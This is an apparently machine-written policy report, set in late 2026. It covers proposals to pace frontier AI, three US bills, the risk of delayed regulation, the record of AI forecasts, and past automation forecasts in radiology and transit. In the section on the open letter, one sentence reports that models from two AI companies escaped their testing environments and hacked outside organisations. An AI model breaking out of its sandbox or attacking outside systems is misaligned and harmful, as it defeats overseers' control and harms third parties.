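In early December the task force published dates for promises that six companies had made in September. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form internal safety monitoring teams, hire outside auditors and announce plans for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a review by independent board members by then. But the promises are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors also have a reason to please the companies, because the companies hire them.

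### The letter and Amodei's plan

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. If each generation speeds up work on the next, people might have very little time to notice and correct a mistake.

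In a Lawfare podcast interview a few days later, Kokotajlo called the letter very encouraging and said that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. He said the companies' plan until recently had basically been to race ahead. His interviewer, Kevin Frazier, noted that in July, models from both companies had escaped their testing environments and hacked outside organisations. By then, the case for new institutions rested on what AI had already done as well as what it might do soon.

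Amodei made a similar request in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, and that work on preventing harm needed time to keep up. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic committed to doing. He also proposed that democratic governments and industry together control the pace of AI, and that the US seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its export controls.

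*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place evaluators inside companies, and let the government block risky training. To prevent full recursive self-improvement, Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. He still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

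*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture occurs when rules serve the companies they are meant to restrain, for example by burdening smaller rivals.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) shares Sacks's distrust of Amodei but argues that the answer to regulatory capture is a stronger government rather than fewer rules. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects that Anthropic is winning the race and that the industry should not regulate itself.

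In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The draft gives both critics some support. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House, and might have made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. He also feared that passing it would forestall stronger laws. If he is right, Anthropic was protecting its interests by trying to keep rules light, not by burdening small rivals with paperwork. Rejecting such plans, as Sacks proposes, would not fix that problem.

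The waiting period in Amodei's November plan could hurt Anthropic, because competitors could catch up while its strongest model sat idle. But if every company has to wait when it reaches the same level, the leader may stay in front. The rule's effect on competition would depend on details that Amodei's outline leaves open, especially who decides that a model is "much stronger".

### Three bills in Congress

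*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals by members of Congress to regulate the most advanced AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a change from the moratorium Republicans sought a year earlier.

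| Bill | Main sponsors | Who would test the models | Distinctive powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding standards, liability for harm to third parties, limits on how fast capabilities grow |

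None of them was law on 4 December 2026. SAFE, the only one with a Republican sponsor (Maloy), was still a discussion draft. Other AI bills have moved slowly too. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September. Bills that haven't passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

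A rule on how fast AI may improve needs a measure of improvement, and current measures may not suit future systems. *Artificial intelligence*, a literature review published by New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, concludes that fixed rules written in advance are ineffective when AI's harms are new and possibly irreversible. It recommends approaches that regulators can adapt, such as releasing a system in stages. SAFE partly follows this advice, because officials rather than Congress would set the limits for each company. That would also give officials a lot of discretion, which Ball and others who would rather wait to regulate have reason to dislike. The review also advises governments to focus more on steering AI than on slowing it, so it offers little support for limits on speed.

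### Eighteen months as a bet

The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as SAFE became law, but most of the bill's other measures would start 18 months later. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. It is six to nine times as long as the waiting period Amodei proposed.

If Congress passed SAFE on 1 July 2027, most of it would take effect in January 2029, around the end of the current presidential term. Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 gave a 28% chance that AI matching top human experts would arrive during this term. Ord's own forecast, published in March 2026, gave about a 10% chance of transformative AI within three years. The main provisions would therefore have something like a 10% to 28% chance of starting too late, depending on whose forecast is right. (The two men were forecasting somewhat different events,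 so the comparison is rough.)

Some of that risk would exist even if the whole law took effect on the day it passed. The extra risk from the delay is

F(t + 1.5) − F(t),

where t is the date of passage in years and F is the probability that the AI in question has arrived by then. Kokotajlo gave about a 10% chance by early 2027 and 28% by January 2029, or roughly nine percentage points a year. An 18-month wait would therefore add about 13 points. On Ord's forecast, spread evenly over the three years, it would add about five. Congress would be betting that 18 months of preparation is worth that risk, whether or not any member had thought about a timeline.

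A regulator needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, and companies need time to learn what the standards require. A law that took effect immediately, with no one to carry it out, might go unenforced. The EU postponed some of the obligations it had imposed because the standards were late.

SAFE's emergency power reduces the risk of waiting, but the Commerce Secretary would still need good evidence to use it. Much of that evidence would presumably come from CAISSI, which is tiny and has no permanent leader. Congress could fund hiring at CAISSI before the rest of the law takes effect, or even before passing such a law. The new staff would be useful under any of the three bills.

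### Delaying AGI or preparing for several futures

*AI 2040*, by Kokotajlo and others for the AI Futures Project, describes a more ambitious plan. In this scenario, called Plan A, the US and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and the agreement delays superintelligence from around 2030 to 2040. All AI research becomes public, so governments can see what is happening and enforce limits, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The two countries also deliberately accept "mutually assured compute destruction", a form of deterrence in which each could destroy the other's AI computing capacity.

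The plan is mainly meant to keep people in control of AI, but it also addresses other dangers. Even if a company kept perfect control of a superintelligence, its chief executive might use it to dominate the government, and rival countries might go to war to prevent that. Public research and more competitors would make it harder for any one group to gain that much power.

Plan A is a recommendation, and Kokotajlo and his coauthors don't expect governments to adopt it. They assume adoption and predict, year by year, what would follow. They call this "scenario scrutiny" and think most AI policies fail it. The exercise exposed a weakness in their own plan. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he may regret writing a scenario in which almost nothing important happens before the deal with China. In the scenario, Congress passes a transparency law in 2027, but the race continues. He now thinks serious domestic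 rules would be easier to achieve and would make the deal more likely.

Plan A also depends heavily on when superintelligence would otherwise arrive. Kokotajlo expects it sooner than 2030, and if it came in 2028, a deal signed in 2029 would be too late. If it would not have arrived until 2045, countries would undergo years of intrusive monitoring to delay something not yet possible. The deal would also have to survive at least two US presidential elections before 2040.

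The DeepMind Institute has reviewed eleven economic policies and compared how each would perform in different scenarios. Anthropic has also published policy ideas in nine categories, covering subjects such as workforce development, permits, taxes and social services. It says it does not know which policies will prove best.

A simplified example with three policies shows why this kind of comparison is useful:

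| Policy | AI changes jobs slowly | AI quickly replaces some occupations | AI can do most jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants for retraining | Some benefit | Large benefit | Little benefit, because few new jobs remain |
| Unemployment pay that lasts longer when joblessness rises | Little extra cost | Large benefit | Helps at first, but needs new funding |
| A regular payment to every adult | Very expensive | Mostly goes to people who still have jobs | Large benefit |

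The longer unemployment pay is never a bad mistake, even in the columns where another policy is better. The US already has a similar programme, Extended Benefits, which adds weeks of payments in states where unemployment rises above a set level. Congress doesn't need to predict a recession or vote again when one comes. A government could design much of its preparation for AI in the same way, with measures that expand only if the problem grows.

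A government using the same method would probably reject Plan A, because the plan is valuable only if superintelligence would otherwise arrive within a limited range of dates. Rejecting it would be a mistake if the plan prevented human extinction in those cases, just as fire insurance can be worth buying even though most years pass without a fire. Comparing scenarios works best for policies such as retraining, where a government can notice a bad choice and try something else.

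### When an early measure backfires

Some early measures help if AGI comes soon but do harm if it comes late. In October 2022, the US restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Buchanan has called the controls robustly good, because they could buy time before powerful AI arrived. Ord warns that by 2035 they may well have backfired, because China will have had a reason to build its own chip industry and 13 years to get good at it.

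Suppose the controls immediately halve China's supply of AI chips but make the supply grow 8% a year faster than it otherwise would. After t years, China has

0.5 × 1.08^t

times as many chips as it would have had without the controls. In 2027 it has 27% fewer. It catches up with where it would have been in 2031, and by 2035 it has 36% more. If AGI arrives in 2027, the controls look like a success. If it arrives in 2038, Ord's median date for transformative AI, they look like a mistake. These numbers are invented, but any policy that weakens a rival now and makes it grow faster afterwards has a date like 2031, when its effect reverses.

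China may take a long time to match the US in chips. It was already trying to make more of its own before the export controls began, so the controls may have sped up that effort only a little. The US could also use the time to reach a safety agreement or build a capable testing agency, either of which might outlast its lead in chips. Amodei wants to keep the controls for now while seeking cooperation with China.

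Ord says the White House considered the danger when it drafted the controls but was focused on shorter timelines. If AGI is late, a government can assign its safety testers to other work, but lifting the export controls in 2031 would not return China's chip industry to its earlier state, because China would still have the factories and engineers who know how to run them.

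## How well AI forecasts have done

The date AGI arrives can affect whether an early measure such as the export controls helps or backfires. Forecasters disagree about that date, but their records since early 2025 give some guidance. Most underestimated how fast AI would improve, especially in mathematics. Most also correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now.

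### Where the forecasts stand

Recent forecasts concern several different events. Ord's essay for Forethought gives his own forecast and Kokotajlo's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events). The newsletter Multiplier gives rough odds based on the views of the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Kokotajlo, published the newest forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

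| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, March 2026 | AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
| Kokotajlo, as of March 2026 | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030; 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
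| AI experts, April–May 2026 | More than half of the survey panel agree that AGI exists | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065 |
| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Greenblatt (approximate) | AI fully automates AI research and development | 25% by September 2028; 50% by March 2031 |
| Kokotajlo's group, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028, depending on the forecaster |

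The experts' median of 2050 is easy to misread. It applies only if the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert considers 80% likely. The chance of agreement by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. (This treats the panel's median answers as if one person had given them all, so it is only approximate.)

The Forecasting Research Institute also used a demanding definition of AGI. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists may not agree that such a system exists until some time after it does. According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, an earlier report on the same panel presented a forecast of how its members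 would vote as the probability of rapid AI progress. The survey team later corrected the wording.

The November forecast has a much shorter timeline because of a report by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive forecast in Kokotajlo's group had put the chance of AI contributing that much at less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues now all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. By that term they mean an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

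Tadepalli's main objection in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) is that METR studied only the automation of AI research. Someone who thinks AI will struggle in other fields, for example because data there are slow to collect, has no reason to change their mind after reading METR's report. Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments, in which case AI would explain less of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

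Forecasters can disagree widely even when they share a model and most of their evidence. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, three members of Kokotajlo's group forecast when the automated coder would arrive. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, about two years earlier than his median at the start of 2026. Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Kokotajlo was 90% confident that it would exist by April 2030, while Lifland was 90% confident only that it would exist by October 2070.

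### Eighteen months of forecasts

In March 2025, Benjamin Todd argued in an article for 80,000 Hours that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares his forecasts and other people's with what happened over the following 18 months. The forecasts below for the two tests are his own and were higher than most people's.

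| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task, in a human expert's time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
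| Share of work tasks people do with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Forecasters were furthest off on famous open problems in mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve one, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, roughly 28 years earlier than that, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that its AI agents had found, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by December 2027. Eric Schmidt was one of the few who predicted it, in July 2025, and Marcus called his forecast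 "pure fantasy". Schmidt's correct forecast gives his views on AI more weight, but it is little evidence of whether AI can make up for ten years of delayed emissions cuts.

Todd attributes some of his errors to thinking in percentage points. When scores are low, a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Scores cannot keep doubling as they approach 100%, so forecasters could instead extrapolate the odds of success, p/(1 − p), where p is the score.

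The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 41% at the end of 2025. The odds of a correct answer therefore rose from about 0.02 to 0.69, a factor of 34. If the odds rose by the same factor again, the score would reach 96% at the end of 2026, while adding another 39 percentage points would give only 80%. AI had already reached 94% by September 2026, but the first method works well here only if the forecaster starts from 2%, a choice that is easier to make in hindsight. OpenAI's o3 model raised the 2024 score to 24% soon after it stood at 2%, and a forecaster who applied the same method from 24% would have predicted just 60% for 2026.

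Some forecasts of AI progress have been close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey in which people forecast AI test scores for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were fairly close on a test of simple computer tasks (60% forecast, 72.6% actual) but 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, they also underestimated revenue and overestimated how prominent AI would become in public opinion. These forecasters had a much easier question than the researchers who were wrong by 28 years, because they were looking only about a year ahead. People who volunteer for such a survey also probably follow AI closely.

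Superforecasters and the general public underestimated recent AI progress the most, although superforecasters had done as well as specialists in an earlier test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions on subjects including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, which 169 people answered in 2022. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. A good record across many subjects apparently gives little assurance of accuracy on one that starts changing unusually fast.

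Company leaders erred in the opposite direction, expecting advances too soon, but their errors were smaller. Todd found that anyone who heard a leader predict something within six months, and assumed it would take six to 18, would have done pretty well. Todd does not apply this adjustment to longer forecasts, and doing so gives a very wide range. In January 2025, Amodei said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Tripling the nearly two-year wait until the end of 2026 would move the date to around the end of 2030. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* was more sceptical of Anthropic's forecast, putting the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

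*AI 2027*, which many people read as a prediction of superintelligence in 2027, also predicted somewhat faster progress than has occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised the figure to about 75% once more data came in. At 75%, a development that the scenario places a year ahead takes 16 months. The group estimated 70% to 90% in its August update. However, the scenario underestimated how much AI companies would earn. It had the largest one earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

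Todd's comparison has two limits that matter to a government. Companies choose what to improve and are likely to target closely watched tests, so scores may rise faster than ability at ordinary work. Narayanan and Kapoor raised the same concern about defining AGI by benchmarks. The comparison also covers a short period, but officials most need forecasts of events five or ten years away, and nobody can score those forecasts yet.

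Revenue is harder to dismiss because customers paid for something. But most forecasters, including those who greatly underestimated how good AI would be at mathematics in 2026, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

### The two predictions for 2026

Two predictions about 2026 figured in arguments about public institutions. The person close to DOGE expected AGI that year, and von der Leyen expected AI to approach human reasoning. By early December, only a few weeks remained for either to come true.

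Von der Leyen's prediction that AI would approach human reasoning has done well, partly because she did not say which kind of reasoning she meant. AI has solved problems that had defeated the world's best mathematicians, which goes well past "approaching" human reasoning in that field. A critic could answer that human reasoning also includes working out what a vague client wants or noticing that a form makes no sense in a particular case.

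The prediction that AGI would arrive in 2026 has failed, if AGI means AI that does nearly all mental work at least as well as people, as it does in this report. One of the better tests is the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients paid for and counts how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, so the professionals did better on most projects. The index covers only work that can be given to a freelancer as a separate project, which leaves out most of what a manager or a disability examiner does.

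The AI companies themselves provide a second piece of evidence, since they have the best models, the most skilled users and a strong reason to automate. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision. If Anthropic still needed people to lead most of that work, an agency with old databases and little experience of AI was unlikely to manage without its experts.

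Other definitions give different answers. OpenAI's charter requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. That is a lower bar than nearly all mental work, but AI's 41.3% on freelance projects is still below half, even without counting physical jobs. The panel's definition requires success on 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is much further away. Brockman and Huang think AGI has already arrived, and by Agüera y Arcas's standard it arrived years before DOGE existed, so the 2026 prediction can be defended under a respectable definition.

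The speaker used the forecast to dismiss the loss of experts. Even if everyone agreed to call Claude Fable 5.2 an AGI, the forecast would justify that dismissal only if AI could do the experts' work. In 2026, IRS representatives still left most calls to their busiest line unanswered, and agencies had refilled thousands of roles.

The prediction may be wrong by only a few years, though. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), when the best agent scored 2.5%. Between then and November 2026, the odds of success rose about 27-fold. Another rise of that size would bring the score to 95% around the end of 2027, although this calculation is as sensitive to its starting point as the one for FrontierMath. Anthropic's table gives only about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Using 21% instead, the same method gives about 73%. And Claude's share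 of leading Anthropic's research had been under 1% in February.

An agency that dismissed its experts in early 2025 because of the forecast would have had to process claims without them for at least two years, even if the forecast was nearly right about the technology.

### Why more code has brought few more releases

AI has changed daily work most in software, so software shows how far gains in ability carry through to finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads also did not keep pace with the extra activity.

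One explanation is that writing code is only part of producing software. Somebody also has to decide what to build, review the changes, test the product and persuade people to use it. Suppose coding takes a share c of the time needed for a release, and AI makes it k times as fast while leaving everything else unchanged. The number of releases a team can produce then rises by a factor of

1 / [(1 − c) + c/k].

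A 180% increase means k is 2.8. If coding takes 36% of the time, the formula gives 1.3, which matches the 30% increase in releases that the researchers observed. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, releases would rise at most 56%, because the team would still need 64% of its original time for everything else.

This is only one possible explanation for the two numbers. The 180% figure is the largest increase in activity that Demirer and colleagues found, and activity is not the same as speed. Teams may also have put more features into each release. The limit is not permanent, because AI can also take over reviewing and testing. But a team has to reorganise before it benefits, and some of the remaining work, such as agreeing on what the product should do, depends on other people.

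In informal polls, Anthropic staff said that AI had made their work up to 12 times as fast by October 2026, according to Tadepalli. METR estimated that Anthropic's overall progress was about twice as fast. Researchers still have to wait for experiments to run, and the computing power for them is limited.

The staff may also be overestimating the benefit to themselves. Tadepalli calculates that if AI really made each researcher even seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to giving up its best models. OpenAI asked its own researchers a question of this kind. The median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model. Tadepalli works out that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3. (The comparison is with an older AI rather than no AI, so the full benefit is larger.)

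A government department that is testing AI could ask its officials the same question, how many colleagues their team would give up to keep the software. An official who is asked only how much faster AI makes the job may remember one report that took a day instead of a working week, and honestly say five times. To say how many colleagues the software is worth, the official also has to think about the rest of the year's work.

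Public agencies have at least as much surrounding work as software companies do. The tax department that acted late on accurate fraud warnings had a better detector but no procedure for using it. If a benefits office reads medical files in a minute but claimants still wait three months for an examination, most of them won't get their decisions any sooner.

### When an agency could hand over its work

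A forecast of AI ability gives an official a rough idea of when a new kind of system might first exist, usually inside an AI company. Once AI can do a particular task well enough, the official's agency still needs time to connect the system to its records, test it, change the agency's rules and train people to supervise it before handing over the task. The agency can't close the office altogether until every task is ready to hand over.

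Suppose an office has five essential tasks, and each has an 80% chance of being ready for AI by 2030. If the five were independent, the chance that all would be ready is

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%.

They are not independent, because one better model may help with all of them, so the true figure is between 33% and 80%. An official who hears "80% by 2030" and plans to close the office that year could easily be relying on an outcome with less than a 50% chance.

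General forecasts are also poor at predicting which tasks AI will master last. AI has improved fastest in fields like mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. No program can check a judgement about how long the roofer can concentrate. If Tadepalli is right that such fuzzy tasks could hold AI back, a benefits agency might automate most of its paperwork well before it could do without its examiners. If Kokotajlo's group is right, the gap between the two might be only months.

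The forecasts are more useful for deciding when to prepare. People have often underestimated AI, so an agency would be unwise to plan for 2029 as if models will stay as they are. It could avoid a ten-year contract for software that may soon be obsolete, and start cleaning up its records now, which would shorten d whenever a comes. It could also keep a set of difficult cases that experienced staff have already decided and test each new model on them. After a few rounds, the agency would have a trend to extrapolate for its own work.

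That trend would have the same weaknesses as any other extrapolation, and it would start with very few data points. But if it were wrong, the agency's own error counts would show it while the examiners still worked there.

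## What earlier failed forecasts of automation cost

Benefits examiners are not the first workers experts have expected AI to replace. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research on neural networks led to today's AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who read medical scans. He said there were already plenty of radiologists and that it was "completely obvious" AI would do better within five years (quoted in Inside Story, 2025). He allowed that it might take ten years, which have now passed.

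### Radiology after 2016

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from the advice that came with it. The prediction has held up fairly well, at least in tests. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that CheXNet, a free model released in 2017, detects pneumonia more accurately than a panel of qualified radiologists, and that American regulators have cleared more than 700 radiology models. The models do less well in hospitals. Their performance can drop by up to 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital that didn't supply the training data, and one radiologist described a model that mistook surgical staples for bleeding.

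The advice looks much worse, and American training programmes as a whole did not follow it. The Association of Program Directors in Radiology (APDR) counts 1,099 training posts in diagnostic radiology in 2018 and 1,230 in 2025. The number fell only once, by seven posts in 2021. A slightly narrower count by the radiology news site AuntMinnie (2026) shows another rise in 2026, from 1,208 to 1,239. Neither count covers 2017, the first year programmes could have reacted to Hinton. But Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth* (2026) reports that posts, including those in related specialties, rose by about a third between 2010 and 2025, which makes a large cut that year unlikely.

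Radiologists' pay also rose. Works in Progress reports an average of $520,000 for 2025, 48% more than in 2015, although inflation accounts for most of that increase. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a 2025 average of $571,000.

Students took the warning more seriously than the programmes did. In a March 2018 survey at 17 Canadian medical schools, 14 respondents said they would have made radiology their first choice if not for AI, according to Radiology Business' *Rise of AI keeping some medical students away from radiology*. Since 70 others did put it first, AI may have deterred about one in six of the students who would otherwise have done so. In *Attitudes and perceptions of UK medical students towards artificial intelligence and radiology*, a survey of 484 students, about half said AI made them less likely to consider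 the specialty.

Students' survey answers are a poor guide to what they later apply for. American applications to diagnostic radiology peaked with the class chosen in 2023, seven years after Hinton's talk, and had fallen 15.5% by 2026. The 2023 class applied in autumn 2022, around the time ChatGPT came out, so the later fall looks more like a reaction to newer AI than to Hinton. RT Medical (2026), a software vendor, suggests uncertainty about AI as one cause. There are probably others, because applications to all specialties fell 6% in the latest year, more than radiology's 3.8%. In a newer survey of 401 Canadian students and junior doctors, which RT Medical also describes, only 2.5% called AI "extremely influential" in how they ranked radiology. AI may have deterred some good candidates, but it has not left many posts empty, since programmes still filled 98% of their diagnostic posts in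 2026.

Hinton was also wrong that there were plenty of radiologists. Britain had 32% fewer consultant radiologists than it needed in 2025, a gap of 2,313 full-time posts, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. The college expects the shortfall to reach 40% by 2030. About four-fifths of the doctors who run radiology departments knew of patients who had got worse because of delays. Three-quarters of departments use AI, but only one in five say it has reduced their workload. In 2025, 38% of departments had a hiring freeze, which the college blames on tight budgets, not on any expectation about AI.

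In the United States, the share of radiologists leaving the profession each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022, according to the American College of Radiology. RSNA's *As the Radiologist Shortage Continues, The Specialty Copes and Hopes for Change* attributes the shortage to early retirement, an older and sicker population that needs more scans, and too few federally funded training posts. None of these causes is a forecast about AI, so the shortage is not a result of Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, but it gives a rough idea of the harm that following the advice would have done.

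Suppose American programmes had stopped admitting trainees in 2018 and started again in 2026. They would have withheld 9,248 posts, equal to about a quarter of the 38,306 radiologists practising in 2022. Training takes about five years after medical school, so existing trainees would have kept qualifying until 2022 and the first new ones would qualify in 2031. With nobody joining in the eight years between and 2.5% leaving each year, the workforce at the end of 2030 would be

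0.975⁸ ≈ 82%

of its 2022 size. Hospitals could have recruited from abroad or paid people to retire later, which would have softened the loss. Restarting in 2021, when Hinton's shorter deadline passed, would have left three years without new radiologists instead of eight, but no one could have shortened the five-year wait for the first of them.

Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, backed one kind of automation too early. In trials, radiologists who used software to help find breast cancer had outperformed those working alone, and from 2001 Medicare paid $7 extra for each screening scan read this way. By 2010, about 74% of American mammograms involved the software. But researchers who examined 430,000 scans from 43 clinics found that the seven clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. Medicare took 17 years to end the extra payments, in 2018, even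 though its mistake was about what software could already do, which should be easier to check than a forecast.

### Rail, buses and self-driving cars

Opponents of public transport plans have also cited forecasts of automation in local votes. In 2014 Florida state senator Jeff Brandes compared a plan for light rail and more buses in Pinellas County to "designing the pony express in the world of the telegraph", according to Morris's *Are Trains and Self-Driving Cars Headed for a (Political) Collision*. Opponents of a 2016 plan for greater Detroit argued that self-driving vehicles might offer something better if the region were not "financially locked for decades" (Human Transit, *How “Innovation” Chatter Limits Urban Mobility Today*). Streetsblog's *Transit Opponents Fight Ballot Measures With the Language of Tech Futurism* (2016) found similar arguments in many of that year's transit votes.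 In Nashville in 2018, campaigners claimed that new technology would make the proposed system obsolete during the 15 to 20 years it would take to build (Apolitical, *Why hype over driverless cars could threaten the future of public transport*).

| Place | Vote | What it has done since |
|---|---|---|
| Pinellas County | Rejected in 2014 | Opened a rapid bus line in 2022, but has no light rail |
| Greater Detroit | Narrowly rejected in 2016 | Has no regional rapid transit network |
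| Seattle area | Approved $54 billion in 2016 | Opened a first extension from the plan in 2025; other lines face delays and higher costs |
| Nashville | Rejected in 2018 | Approved a cheaper plan in 2024, mainly for buses, pavements and traffic signals |

The technology argument alone did not decide these votes. Seattle's opponents said Uber made high-capacity transit unnecessary, and they lost. Nashville's plan had many other problems. Planetizen's *Nashville's Next Transit Referendum Must Focus on Mobility, Not Development* (2018) describes opposition from tax critics, suburban drivers and people who feared the plan would push residents out of their neighbourhoods. Planetizen's report on the result also cites money from outside opponents and the resignation of the mayor who had championed the plan. Indianapolis asked voters for a fraction of the money Nashville wanted, mostly for more frequent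 buses, and they approved it.

The Nashville forecast has not failed yet, since 15 to 20 years from 2018 is 2033 to 2038. It also looks more likely to come true than it did a few years ago. People who voted no in 2018 because they expected driverless cars were right that the cars were coming. In spring 2025 the driverless taxi company Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in American cities, and that September it announced plans to enter Nashville the next year.

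Whether driverless cars can replace trains depends partly on road space, which automation does little to change. A traffic lane carries perhaps 1,800 cars an hour, or 2,700 people at an average of 1.5 per car. A 400-passenger train every four minutes carries 6,000. If driverless cars could follow each other closely enough to double the traffic, the lane would carry 5,400 people, and fewer if some cars were empty on the way to their next customer. But many American light rail lines never get that busy, and on a suburban route where the bus carries six people, a driverless taxi could well be cheaper and faster.

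Randal O'Toole, a longtime critic of rail, argued that Uber and Lyft together already provided more than ten times as many trips as American light rail. But Uber's figure was worldwide, and a count of trips doesn't show whether a city's busiest streets would have room for train passengers if they traveled by car.

Nobody seems to have measured what the rejected plans would have done for people who needed a bus or train in the meantime. Nashville's two votes were six years apart, and a taxi service planned for 2026 did not help a resident without a car in 2019. Some of the benefits of Nashville's rejected plan would have come late anyway, since its lines were due to open gradually into the 2030s.

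### A billion dollars for machine intelligence

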